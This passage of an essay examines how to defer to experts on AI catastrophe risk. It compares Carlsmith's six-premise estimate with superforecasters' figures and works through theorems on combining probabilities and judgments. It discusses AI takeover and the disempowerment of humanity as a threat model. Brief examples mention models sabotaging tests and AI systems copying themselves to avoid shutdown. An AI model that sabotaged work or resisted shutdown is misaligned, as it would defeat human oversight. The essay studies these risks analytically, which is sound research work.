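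The friend's record partly answers McGrath's problem, because Enoch can check it against his own later opinions. Nobody has a record like that on whether to let machines inherit the future. You could look for thinkers who were right early about related questions, such as slavery or cruelty to animals, but you would be choosing them in hindsight from thousands.

### How stable philosophers' judgments are

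If philosophical training improved moral judgment, you would expect it to protect people from irrelevant influences. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave pairs of moral puzzles, in varying order, to 324 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside academia.

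In one pair of puzzles, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can save them by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other, by pushing someone into its path. People who read about the push first were more likely to judge the two actions alike. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. It even affected whether the philosophers later endorsed general moral principles, such as that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect.

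In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested framing, using a version of a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the original, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. You can either save exactly 200 of them or take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In the 1981 experiment, 72% of people chose the certain option when it was described as 200 people being saved, but only 22% chose it when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying.

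Framing affected the philosophers in the 2015 experiment at least as much as it affected other academics. Philosophers who reported expertise on these issues did no better. Making people wait and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effect.

These experiments used short puzzles, so they don't show that philosophers are bad at long arguments. But to assess Carlsmith's last premise, readers also have to judge a strange imaginary case. His reviewers reached it after imagining AI systems doing a trillion dollars of damage and then taking over. Some might have answered differently after reading about a civilisation of wise and happy machines.

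### If there are no moral facts

Ayer thought moral judgments express attitudes and so can't be true or false. If he was right, nobody can be your superior or your peer on a purely moral question, because there is nothing to be right about. Neither superiority nor peerhood would then give you a reason to move toward the superforecasters' values.

You could still learn from other people. Bertrand Russell also came to think that moral judgments can't be true or false, but Singer explains that Russell made an exception for questions about means. Once you take a goal as given, whether a practice serves it is a scientific question. If all you care about is preventing suffering, someone else may know better than you whether an AI takeover would cause it. They may also notice that some of your attitudes conflict.

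In his reply to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith takes a view between these positions. He thinks the right values for us to pursue depend closely on what we happen to care about. On that view, another person could judge your values better than you do, but probably by understanding you well, as an old friend sometimes does. An AI system might understand your values perfectly and still not share them, so Carlsmith doesn't expect greater intelligence to give AI systems better values.

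### Whether experts can report facts without values

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make a value judgment whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide whether it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. You should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*. If he is right, you can't simply take the facts from experts and supply the values yourself.

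Suppose an AI company runs 300 independent tests and its model sabotages none of them. The company can be about 95% confident that the model would sabotage fewer than 1% of such tests. If its engineers announce that the model is safe, they have decided that this is good enough. Someone more worried about sabotage could accept all the test results and still disagree.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. A doctor vaccinating a child may need to be more confident that a vaccine is safe than a vet vaccinating a monkey, but both can use the same probability.

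Rudner anticipated this reply. He thought a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, which raises the same problem. But forecasters can act on a probability without treating it as settled, and they can say how rough it is.

Heather Douglas raised a harder problem in 2000. Values can influence the evidence before anyone calculates a probability. One of her examples is research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. If a pathologist counts the doubtful slides as cancer, regulators are less likely to miss a real danger but more likely to restrict a harmless chemical.

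People who test AI systems have to make similar choices. If a model clearly sabotages 5 runs out of 1,000 and behaves suspiciously in another 20, its sabotage rate could be anything from 0.5% to 2.5%, depending on how the testers count the suspicious runs. They can publish both figures and let readers choose, but they can't do that for every small decision in a large project. Jeffrey's method therefore reduces the influence of experts' values on the results but probably doesn't remove it.

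### Keeping your own values

For Carlsmith's last premise, you could ask forecasters only what an AI takeover would be like, and then judge for yourself how bad that would be. Suppose they gave these probabilities, assuming a takeover happens:

- 30% that everyone dies
- 50% that people live comfortably without power, and the AI systems aren't conscious
- 20% that people live comfortably without power, alongside billions of happy, conscious AI systems

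If you think permanently losing power is always a catastrophe, your figure for the premise is 100%. If you think the happy AI systems would make up for the loss, it is 80%. If you think only extinction would be a catastrophe, it is 30%. People who agreed on all the facts could therefore disagree even more than Carlsmith and the superforecasters do.

You can keep your own values and still be open to criticism of them. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, thinks moral philosophers can help people make more informed choices, even if people weigh the drawbacks and benefits of each theory differently. You can use philosophers' work this way without deciding whether any of them is your moral superior.

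The superforecasters' 40% doesn't separate facts from values. It may combine answers from people who expect AI systems to treat us well and people who wouldn't much mind losing power. You might want to defer to the first group, but you have no reason to defer to the second unless you share their values.

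## A worked case: deferring premise by premise with published figures

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, had superforecasters review Carlsmith's report and assign their own probability to each of his six premises. The results let you try partial deference with real numbers. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, supported the review with a $231,000 contract.

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters made their forecasts independently. They then challenged each other's reasoning on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and everyone could revise their forecasts until May 2023. The figures below are the medians of everyone's last forecasts, as Carlsmith reported them.

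| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Larger figure ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 1.2 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 1.5 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 2.6 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 |
| *Product* | 5.1% | 0.21% | 25 |

Both columns are historical inputs, not current estimates. Carlsmith had raised his total above 10% by May 2022. In mid-2025, superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel most often expected AI in 2040 to rank as a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, but nine months later they most often expected a "technology of the century", like electricity.

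The superforecasters gave higher figures than Carlsmith for the first three premises and lower figures for the last three. Multiplying only the first four gives 13.5% for Carlsmith and 10.4% for the superforecasters. So they roughly agreed about the chance of a trillion dollars of damage, and nearly all of the 25-fold gap comes from the last two premises, which cover what would follow.

### Why the superforecasters said 1%

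The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.21%, but when Good Judgment asked directly for the probability that all six are true, the median answer was 1%. One possible reason is that the product of the medians can differ from the median of each person's product. Suppose three people judge two premises. One says 10% and 80%, another says 80% and 10%, and the third says 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. But the three people's own products are 8%, 8% and 1%, so the median product is 8%.

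The multiple-stage fallacy may also have lowered the product, but it can't easily explain the whole pattern. In the first round, the product of the median premise estimates was about 0.9%, higher than the median overall estimate of 0.3%. Most of the superforecasters seem to have got their overall figure by multiplying their own probabilities for the premises. A few clearly didn't, including one whose probabilities multiply to 0.4% but whose overall estimate was 15%.

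The superforecasters also answered simpler questions, giving a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that losing control of it causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of about 2.4%, although this again multiplies medians and covers 130 more years. Anyone deferring to the superforecasters therefore has to decide whether their view is 0.21%, 1% or something higher. The calculations below use the separate premises because partial deference requires them.

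### Totals above and below both parties

| How you combine the figures | Total |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith on everything | 5.1% |
| Superforecasters on everything | 0.21% |
| Superforecasters on the first three premises, Carlsmith on the last three | 10.3% |
| Carlsmith on the first three premises, superforecasters on the last three | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters on timelines and incentives only | 7.1% |
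| Superforecasters on timelines and disempowerment only | 0.79% |
| Superforecasters on timelines, incentives, high-impact failures and disempowerment | 0.34% |
| Superforecasters on everything except catastrophe | 0.50% |
| Average of the two figures for each premise | 2.1% |
| Average of the two products | 2.7% |

Suppose you think superforecasters are better judges of how technology will develop, and Carlsmith is a better judge of what misaligned systems would do. You might then use the superforecasters' figures for the first three premises and his for the rest. The result is 10.3%, twice Carlsmith's own total, even though you deferred to the less worried party on half the argument. If you do the reverse, you get 0.10%, half the superforecasters' product.

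There are 64 ways to assign six premises to two parties. The highest product, 10.3%, comes from using the larger figure for every premise, and the lowest, 0.10%, comes from using the smaller. Seven of the 64 products are higher than the product of either party's own six figures, and seven are lower than both.

### Which premises count as forecasts

You could defer to the superforecasters on forecasts and to Carlsmith on everything else, but you would first have to decide which premises are forecasts.

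A narrow reading gives 7.1%. It counts only timelines and incentives as forecasts, because they concern technology and economics, while the later premises depend on how misaligned agents behave. A wider reading gives 0.34%. It also counts high-impact failures and disempowerment as forecasts, because they depend on how companies and governments respond to danger. Two people could follow the same rule, use the same published figures and agree about who is better at what, and their estimates could still differ by a factor of about 21.

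The two readings differ on high-impact failures and disempowerment, and disempowerment accounts for most of the gap. Switching a premise from one party to the other multiplies or divides the total by that premise's ratio in the first table, regardless of how you assign the others. The factor is 8 for disempowerment, 2.6 for high-impact failures and 1.1 for incentives. The classification of disempowerment therefore needs a good justification, whereas a mistake in classifying incentives would do little harm.

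The narrow reading is hard to defend on that point, since disempowerment is closer to a pure forecast than incentives is. If you defer on timelines and disempowerment, the two premises that are most clearly forecasts, you get 0.79%. But superforecasters are not necessarily good at every kind of forecast, and their record includes nothing like the aftermath of an AI disaster. For that reason, someone could reasonably keep Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment, or choose a figure between his and the superforecasters'.

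All ten totals in the table are far below 50%, so they all imply that a catastrophe of this kind probably won't happen by 2070. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that rules for combining probabilities can lead to the same decision at a 50% threshold while producing substantially different estimates. The differences matter at lower thresholds. If you would support an expensive safety law whenever the risk was above 1%, only five of the ten totals would lead you to support it.

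### Two ways to average

If you consider Carlsmith and the superforecasters peers on everything, you might average their estimates, but the result depends on the order of the calculation. Averaging their figures for each premise and then multiplying gives 2.1%, while multiplying each set of figures first and then averaging gives 2.7%.

*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (Yang 2024) illustrates the difference with an example. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of no disease outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one. Bob is certain of a severe one. You trust them equally, and then learn that there is an outbreak. Alice must now be certain it is mild, and Bob is still certain it is severe. If you average their new opinions, you give each possibility 50%. But Alice thought an outbreak was unlikely and Bob expected one, so you have a reason to trust Bob more. If you average their original opinions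 and then update on the news, you get a 91% chance that the outbreak is severe.

Something similar happens with the last premise, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith's figures give a 5.4% chance that AI disempowers humanity, and the superforecasters' figures give 0.52%. If it did happen, he would have given it about ten times the probability they did. Averaging the two products therefore gives him 91% of the weight on this premise. The combined figure is then 90%, instead of the 67.5% you get by averaging his 95% and their 40%.

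That shift in weight makes sense if the last premise is a forecast of how AI systems would treat us, but not if it is a value judgment. Someone who was wrong about whether people would lose power could still be right about how bad that would be. One solution is to average the estimates only as far as disempowerment, which gives 3.0%, and then multiply by your own figure for the last premise.

The opposite mistake is to look at each answer in isolation. In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), Mr. X wants to know whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California, and phones two political science professors he doesn't know. He also asks each of them how likely it is that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one of them thinks it quite likely, Mr. X should disregard that professor's answer about the residence too. If he had asked only about the residence, he would have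 had no reason to prefer either professor.

Simple averages also depend heavily on the larger number. If the superforecasters' product had been zero instead of 0.21%, the average of the two products would have been 2.6% instead of 2.7%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that "means are misleading" when uncertain conditional probabilities span several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, but Bates prefers to present the whole range of possible answers, in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

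### Why every mixture is coherent

The total is higher than either party's own, but it contains no contradiction. On the superforecasters' figures, 8,000 of 10,000 possible futures satisfy the timelines premise, 7,200 also satisfy incentives, and 4,176 also satisfy alignment difficulty. On Carlsmith's figures, 65% of those 4,176 futures contain high-impact failures, which leaves about 2,714. Disempowerment follows in about 1,086 of these, and 1,031 end in catastrophe.

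Each figure is a share of the futures in which the earlier premises hold, so it can be anything from 0% to 100% without conflicting with the earlier figures. Every future either fails at one of the six premises or satisfies them all, and the probabilities of those seven outcomes always add up to 100%. Unconditional figures from different people can contradict each other. For example, one person's 10% chance of high-impact failures would contradict another's 20% chance of disempowerment, because in Carlsmith's argument disempowerment can only follow high-impact failures.

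Coherence is therefore a very weak test. All 64 mixtures pass it, and so would someone who thought every premise was 99% likely.

### Different pictures behind the same premise

When you defer to different people on different premises, your overall estimate can fall outside the range of theirs and still be right. Suppose you can reach an island only if a bridge is open and a ferry is running. A ranger knows that the bridge is almost certainly open, but guesses that there is a 20% chance the ferry is running. A harbourmaster knows that the ferry is almost certainly running, but guesses that there is a 20% chance the bridge is open. Each puts your chances of reaching the island at about 20%, but if you trust each of them on what they know, you should be nearly certain of getting there. This works because both mean the same thing by "the bridge is open", and the ferry's chances of running don't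 depend on why the bridge is open.

Neither condition clearly holds for Carlsmith's premises. His third premise is that it would be "much harder" to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy. Suppose Reyes and Lund agree about everything. They think there is a 20% chance that alignment is severely difficult and a 40% chance that it is mildly difficult. They expect serious failures in 80% of the severe cases, 5% of the mild ones, and none of the others, so both put the overall chance of serious failures at 18%.

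But Reyes counts only severe difficulty as "much harder", and so answers 20% for alignment difficulty and 80% for failures. Lund counts mild difficulty too, and answers 60% and 30%. Combining Lund's first answer with Reyes's second gives 48%, and the reverse gives 6%. Both totals are far from what either of them believes, even though they disagree only about what "much harder" means.

Carlsmith recognised this problem, noting that people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently, whereas one person working through the whole argument can stick to a single interpretation. He thought the overall probability of permanent disempowerment was less ambiguous. The problem arose in the review itself, where one superforecaster gave separate sets of answers for two definitions of "strategic awareness" and Carlsmith averaged them.

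The superforecasters' higher figure for alignment difficulty and lower figure for high-impact failures are what you would expect if they used a looser standard for "much harder", as Lund does. You can't tell from the published medians whether they did. But treating the first four premises as one block reduces the effect of a difference in wording between the third and fourth. Combining the superforecasters' 10.4% for the block with Carlsmith's figures for the last two premises gives a total of 4.0%. Combining Carlsmith's figure for the block with the superforecasters' figures for the last two gives 0.27%. Both totals are between the parties' own, whereas dividing the argument one premise earlier gave 10.3% and 0.10%.

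Engineers of large forecasting systems face the same difficulty. *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* (Smith, Barons and Leonelli, 2015) describes how to combine probabilities from panels of experts when each panel covers only its own field. In a system for food policy, crop experts might forecast harvests while doctors and nutritionists assess the effects of malnutrition. All the panels must agree beforehand on the variables and on how they depend on one another. If the food production and transport panels assume different oil prices, their combined forecast isn't justified. Smith and colleagues also think the system needs, in addition to formal coherence, an explanation that an outside auditor would find plausible.

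Carlsmith and the superforecasters agreed on a list of premises but not on a detailed account of how each premise leads to the next. They may, for example, have imagined different disasters when they judged whether humanity could recover from a trillion dollars of damage. Anyone who uses the 10.3% should be able to describe a future in which the superforecasters are right about why alignment is hard and Carlsmith is right about what happens afterwards.

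### Supposing something you find implausible

Suppose someone asks you to assume that Switzerland has invaded France, and then asks whether it will win. You will say no if you imagine today's Switzerland with a reckless government, but you may say yes if you imagine a Switzerland that has spent fifty years becoming a great power. You aren't told which to imagine, and the less likely you thought the invasion was, the less your ordinary knowledge of Switzerland helps.

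Some of the superforecasters had to answer questions like this. One of them put high-impact failures at 0.001%. Combined with their earlier answers, this implied about a 1 in 290,000 chance of the whole situation arising. They then had to say how likely disempowerment would be in that situation, and answered 1%. But if the situation arose, it would be strong evidence that they had misunderstood something important about AI, and they would have to guess what.

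Less extreme cases can also go wrong. Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident that society is good at containing AI failures. If it is, high-impact failures have a 10% chance of happening and, if they happen, a 1% chance of leading to disempowerment. If it isn't, those chances are 85% and 50%. The forecaster's overall chance of high-impact failures should then be 25%, the same as the superforecasters' median. If the failures happen, society is probably bad at containing them, and the chance of disempowerment is about 34%. A forecaster who was still 80% confident in society after the failures would put it at 11%.

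These grounds aren't enough to dismiss the superforecasters' 5%, though. Their medians imply a 10.4% chance of reaching the disempowerment premise, only slightly below Carlsmith's 13.5%. So as a group they didn't find the supposition much less likely than he did, even if some of them found it absurd. They may expect people to regain control after a disaster. Nobody can score an answer to the fifth premise unless the first four come true.

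### Why Carlsmith moved only a little

Carlsmith mostly kept to his own view, partly because he found the superforecasters' written reviews unpersuasive, but he became somewhat less confident in it. He reasoned that if higher figures from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him less worried. Suppose he had started at 10% and thought there was an 80% chance that their figures would be lower than his. If higher figures would have raised his estimate to 18%, lower ones should reduce it to 8%, because 80% of 8% plus 20% of 18% is 10%. The less the result surprised him, the less he should change his estimate. Carlsmith thinks he would have expected lower figures, but he didn't write down a forecast before seeing them.

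His complaint about the written reviews is weaker than it looks, as he partly concedes. He suspects that much of the skill in forecasting lies in weighing considerations rather than identifying them. A good forecaster could then write an unimpressive review and still have the more accurate estimate. That would be a reason to give the superforecasters' figures more weight than their arguments seem to deserve, at least on the premises where their skill carries over.

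## What the theorems on combining expert judgments allow

If you take the probabilities of some premises from Carlsmith and others from the superforecasters, you can get a risk of 10.3%, although neither party's own figures multiply to more than 5.1%. For yes-or-no judgments about connected claims, no rule can both follow the better judge on each premise and never overrule a conclusion that everybody shares. For probabilities, whether a better rule exists depends on how you state the premises and how much weight an agreement deserves when people reach it for different reasons.

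### A committee that rejects what its experts imply

Dietrich and List (2008), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, imagine a committee on climate change. Half its members are experts on carbon dioxide emissions, and the other half on how the climate responds to them. The committee lets each half decide the question it knows about. It also follows the *unanimity principle*: it must accept whatever all its members accept.

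| | Emissions are above a critical threshold | If they are, there will be global warming | There will be global warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on emissions | True | False | False |
| Experts on the climate's response | False | True | False |

Each member's opinions are consistent. The emissions experts think emissions are very high but won't cause warming. The climate experts think very high emissions would cause warming, but they don't think emissions are that high. If the committee follows its experts on each question, it accepts that emissions are very high and that warming will follow if they are. It must then accept that there will be warming, which every member rejects.

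The same thing could happen on a panel about AI. Its machine-learning researchers might expect developers to build systems with dangerous goals, but trust governments to contain them. Its political scientists might think governments would fail to contain such systems, but not expect anyone to build them. If the panel defers to each group on its own subject, it has to predict a catastrophe that none of its members expects.

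Dietrich and List prove that this can happen under any rule for turning members' judgments into a group judgment, provided that:

- the rule works for every combination of consistent opinions, with each member taking a side on every claim
- at least two members each decide at least one claim
- the group accepts whatever everyone accepts
- the claims are connected.

The claims on a list are connected if, for any two of them, some further set of claims on the list is compatible with each but not with both together. This must also hold when either or both of the two are replaced with their negations. For example, "there will be no warming" is compatible with high emissions, and also with the claim that high emissions would cause warming, but not with both.

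To prove this, suppose Ines decides claim p and Omar decides claim q. Because the claims are connected, there is a set of claims Y that is consistent with p and with q, but not with both together (if necessary, swap p or q for its negation). Let Ines accept p and everything in Y, let Omar accept q and everything in Y, and let everyone else accept either of these combinations. Each person's opinions are consistent. But the group has to accept p because Ines does, q because Omar does, and Y because everyone does, and these can't all be true.

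The result also holds for groups of experts, such as two camps, even if a group decides a claim only when all its members agree. In practice a camp would seldom decide a claim under that rule, since Carlsmith's less worried reviewers disagreed with one another about nearly every premise.

The theorem generalises a paradox about personal freedom that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. In Dietrich and List's version, Lewd and Prude each own a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd wants to read his copy, and if he does, he wants Prude to read the book too, because he would enjoy Prude's disgust. Prude would rather neither of them read it, but if Lewd does, Prude wants to read it too, to know what Lewd has been exposed to. If each of them decides only about his own reading, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, although both wanted Prude to read it if Lewd did.

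*Consistent rights on property spaces* (Kretz 2021) gives a general test for when such powers are compatible. The test applies to any set of claims that can't all be true together but could be if any one were dropped. If different groups have the power to decide those claims, at least one person must belong to all the groups. The unanimity principle counts as a power held by the group of all members. The climate committee fails the test because nobody belongs to both halves. Someone who belonged to both could not consistently accept high emissions, accept the link to warming and deny the warming, so at least one of those judgments would lack the full support it needed.

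A panel on AI risk could therefore avoid the paradox by including someone who counts as an expert on every premise. That might be possible with two premises, but with Carlsmith's six, that person would have to belong to the expert groups on machine learning, economics, government and ethics.

### Which escapes the AI dispute permits

Dietrich and List describe three situations in which a group can respect both its experts and its unanimous opinions. The paradox disappears, for example, if one member defers to the others on all their subjects. Suppose one of the emissions experts takes the climate experts' word that high emissions would cause warming. She then has to expect warming herself, so the committee no longer rejects it unanimously. One such member is enough because the group can adopt her opinions, which are consistent, match the experts' opinions on every subject, and include everything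 that all the members accept.

People in the AI dispute seldom defer like this. Carlsmith mostly kept his own figures after seeing the superforecasters', and the two groups in the 2023 debate barely changed their views in eight weeks. You could be the deferring member yourself, if you count as part of the group and take every premise from the relevant expert. But that is a technicality, because all the experts would still reject your conclusion and you would still want to know whether they were right.

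It also helps if one member has no opinion on other people's subjects, but this means she must also stay silent on conclusions that depend on those subjects. An emissions expert who accepts that emissions are high and denies that there will be warming has implicitly taken a side on the effects of emissions, even if she says nothing about them directly.

A survey organiser could arrange this by asking machine-learning researchers only about training, political scientists only about governments, and nobody for an overall estimate. This is probably the most realistic escape for AI, but it works by not collecting the opinions that would have caused the conflict. The researchers and political scientists may all still think a catastrophe is unlikely, and the survey will miss any good reasons they have for thinking so.

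The last way out is to give people power only over claims that aren't connected. Dietrich and List compare this to people living on separate desert islands, where nothing true of one island affects the others. But Carlsmith's six premises, treated as yes-or-no claims, are all connected to one another. You can accept any five and still deny that there will be a catastrophe, but you can't deny it if you accept all six.

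A group that can't use any of these escapes has to give something up. One option Dietrich and List mention is to let an expert's power lapse when it conflicts with a unanimous judgment. An outsider could apply this to AI by deferring to the experts on each premise, but if the combined estimate falls outside the range of everyone's own estimates, finding out why before accepting it.

### The same weight on every premise

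Most people in the AI dispute give probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, and you can compromise between probabilities. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, study *premise-based pooling*, in which a group first combines its members' probabilities for each premise and then works out its other probabilities from the results. The group's probability for a premise depends only on its members' probabilities for that premise.

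Partial deference, such as giving an engineer most of the weight on one premise and a political scientist most of the weight on another, can produce absurd results. Suppose Vega knows most about whether AI systems will be able to copy themselves across the internet, and Holm knows most about whether they will be able to avoid being shut down. Both are certain that a system that can copy itself can avoid shutdown. Vega thinks there is a 90% chance of each ability, and Holm thinks there is a 10% chance of each. Deferring to Vega on copying and Holm on shutdown gives a 90% chance that systems can copy themselves and a 10% chance that they can avoid shutdown. There is then at least an 80% chance that they can do the first but not the second, which Vega and Holm agree is impossible.

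Dietrich and List prove that, under certain conditions, the only way to prevent such results is to use a weighted average with the same weights on every premise. If there are n people, and person i gives premise A the probability Pᵢ(A), the group's probability must be

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A).

The weights add up to 1, and nobody's weight can change from one premise to the next. You may trust the engineer more than the political scientist, but only by the same amount on every premise.

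Whether this follows depends on which agreements the group has to preserve and on how closely the premises are linked.

| Shared certainty that the group must preserve | The weights must be the same on every premise if |
|---|---|
| Certainty about any claim, including combinations of premises | there are at least three premises and they don't form a nested chain |
| Certainty that one premise holds if another does | three or more of the premises or their negations can't all be true, though any smaller selection of them can |
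| Certainty about single premises only | the premises are linked more tightly, for instance because they divide AI's possible arrival dates into three periods |

In a *nested chain*, each claim implies the one before it. If all three climate claims count as premises, they meet the conditions in the first two rows but not the condition in the third. So a group that only wants to preserve certainty about single premises could treat those claims differently. Dietrich and List think it may be reasonable to want only that, because people can agree about a combination of claims without agreeing about any of the claims in it.

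You could also reject the assumption that the group's probability for a premise depends only on what people think of that premise. The case of the professor who thought Richard Nixon might be an extraterrestrial is a good reason to do so.

These theorems are about unconditional probabilities, and Carlsmith's are conditional, so the results don't apply directly to his premises. An unconditional version of his argument would use the probability that the first premise is true, then that the first two are both true, and so on up to all six. These claims form a nested chain, which is the exception in the first row. So the theorems don't rule out taking each conditional probability from a different person, and all 64 mixtures of Carlsmith's and the superforecasters' figures are coherent.

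But taking conditional premises from different people can overturn even a certainty they share. Suppose one person is certain that alignment will be hard and that no serious failures will follow. Another is certain that alignment will be easy, but also certain that serious failures would follow if it were hard. Both think there is no chance that alignment will be hard and serious failures will follow. If you defer to the first on whether alignment will be hard and to the second on whether failures would follow if it is, you become certain that alignment will be hard and serious failures will follow.

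### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Dunn and Petrov were in a milder version of that position. Both gave a 9% chance that alignment would be hard and serious failures would follow, but for opposite reasons. *Confidence, consensus and aggregation* (Hill 2023) uses the same numbers in a central bank example, where the probabilities for the separate parts aren't conditional.

The bank's committee wants to raise interest rates, but only if this would do limited damage to both the labour market and the property market. Laura, a labour specialist, gives a 90% chance that damage to the labour market will be limited, a 10% chance that damage to the property market will be, and a 9% chance that both will be. Ray, a property specialist, gives 10%, 90% and 9% for the same three outcomes.

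Any weighted average of 9% and 9% is 9%, so a committee that averages the economists' opinions won't raise rates. But if it follows each economist on their own market, it gets a 90% chance of limited damage in each. The chance of limited damage in both is then 81% if the markets are independent, and at least 80% even if they aren't, because each market has only a 10% chance of worse damage. The committee can't coherently believe 90%, 90% and 9%, so it has to overrule either a specialist or the 9% that both economists agree on.

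*Respect for experts vs. respect for unanimity* (Herzberg 2017) proves that the paradox of expert rights extends to probabilities in general. A 2021 corrigendum amends the paper, but Laura and Ray's numbers alone show that the conflict can arise. An earlier version, *Respect for experts or respect for unanimity?* (Herzberg 2014), suggests avoiding the conflict either by excluding combinations of opinions in which the experts' powers might conflict or by considering only questions that aren't all interdependent. Both options resemble the escapes for yes-or-no judgments and are about as hard to use for AI.

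Economists call agreements like Laura and Ray's *spurious unanimity*. Two of Carlsmith's reviewers, Wallace and the anonymous software engineer, are a real example. Both put the overall risk at 2%, Wallace because he doubted that advanced enough systems would arrive by 2070, and the engineer because of early warnings. If you use the engineer's 70% for the last premise, which Wallace didn't estimate, then following the engineer on the first three premises and Wallace on the next two gives 18%, while swapping them on those five gives 0.15%.

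Wallace and the engineer both arrive at 2%, but their agreement supports that figure less than agreement usually would, because each rejects the other's reason for it. If the engineer is right that such systems are coming, Wallace's main ground for optimism is gone. The engineer's is gone too if Wallace is right about what those systems would do. This doesn't show that 18% is correct, because Wallace might be less sure of serious failures in a world where systems arrived as easily as the engineer expects.

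### Weighting people by their confidence

Hill thinks a group needs to know both its members' probabilities and how confident they are in each one. That confidence is separate from how high the probability is. For example, you can be very confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but much less confident in your guess that a stranger's restaurant has a 90% chance of failing.

The more confident someone is about an issue, the less they should have to compromise on it. In one version of Hill's rule, the group chooses the probabilities that make this sum as small as possible:

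Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (pⱼ − pᵢⱼ)²

Here pⱼ is the group's probability on issue j, pᵢⱼ is person i's probability on that issue, and wᵢⱼ is the person's confidence in it. There is a penalty for moving the group's probability away from anyone's opinion, and it is larger where that person is more confident. The group's probabilities must also be coherent. For the bank, this means that the chance of limited damage to both markets can't be higher than the chance for either one, or lower than the sum of the two separate chances minus 100%.

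If Laura and Ray each have a confidence of 0.75 about their own market and 0.25 about the other's, the result depends on what they think about the two markets together.

| Their opinion about the two markets together | Labour | Property | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9%, with almost no confidence | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| The markets are independent | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| 9%, with overwhelming confidence | 54.5% | 54.5% | 9% |

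In the first row, the group moves most of the way toward each specialist's opinion, and the closest coherent figure to 9% is then 40%. The group can keep the 9% only if Laura and Ray are much more confident in it than in their opinions about the separate markets.

This helps show where people who rank the camps on each subclaim disagree with people who weigh only overall conclusions. You can't tell from Dunn and Petrov's probabilities alone how they each reached 9%. If they multiplied two numbers, and each was unsure of one of them, there is little reason to preserve their agreement. If each thought mostly about the whole course of events and worked out the separate premises only because someone asked, the 9% may be the most reliable thing they said.

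Hill also proves that, under certain assumptions, this kind of rule has a lower average error and a lower Brier score than giving everyone equal weight. The main assumption is that whoever tends to be more accurate on an issue is also more confident about it and gives less variable answers. Psychologists have found some evidence for this, since in many tasks people are more confident when they are right. People may be overconfident in general, as long as the better judge of each issue is still the more confident one.

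The assumption is much less safe for AI. Hill knows of no psychological studies of how confident people are in the probabilities they report. Someone answering a factual question can often remember how similar questions turned out, but nobody has learned from past AI catastrophes when to trust their own judgment. If a modest expert on government disagrees with a brash engineer about how governments would respond to an AI catastrophe, Hill's rule could give more weight to the engineer. Using people's confidence would be safer on questions where you can check whether more confident people are more accurate, such as questions about the results of experiments on current models.

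### Why an average can't be right for learning

A committee may have good reasons to average its members' opinions, such as treating them fairly. But if you only want to find out how dangerous AI is, other people's opinions are evidence, and averaging is usually the wrong way to use them.

Suppose two experts each know everything you know and more, and differ from you only in what they know. If you hear from just one, you should adopt that expert's probability. Now suppose you hear from both. The first gives a claim a 30% chance, but the second has learned for certain that it is false and says 0%. You should also say 0%, which gives the first expert no weight. If the experts had swapped reports, the second would get no weight, so no fixed pair of weights gives the right answer in both cases.

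The problem also arises when the experts are uncertain. Suppose the first expert says 30% and you adopt that figure. You then expect your opinion to average 30% after you hear the second expert. If your final opinion is an average of the two reports with fixed weights, you must also expect the second report to average 30%. The same reasoning applies with the experts reversed. Each report must therefore equal the value you expect for the other, whatever the reports turn out to be, which is mathematically possible only if the two experts always agree. Choosing new weights for each premise doesn't help, because the problem already arises with one premise.

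The right answer can also lie well outside the range of the reports. Suppose you and two experts all start with a 1% estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Each expert then finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 10%. Their average is 10%, but you should end up at about 55%. The odds start at 1 to 99, and each expert's evidence multiplies them by 11, so the combined odds are 121 to 99. Christensen's example of the peers at 92% and 91% has the same explanation.

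This calculation can't turn the published estimates of AI risk into 55%, because the people who made them read the same arguments and didn't all start at 1%. It also doesn't settle the dispute between Elga and Kelly about peers who share your evidence. But it does give you a reason to ask how much of the evidence behind two estimates is the same before you average them.

### Which method finds the truth more often

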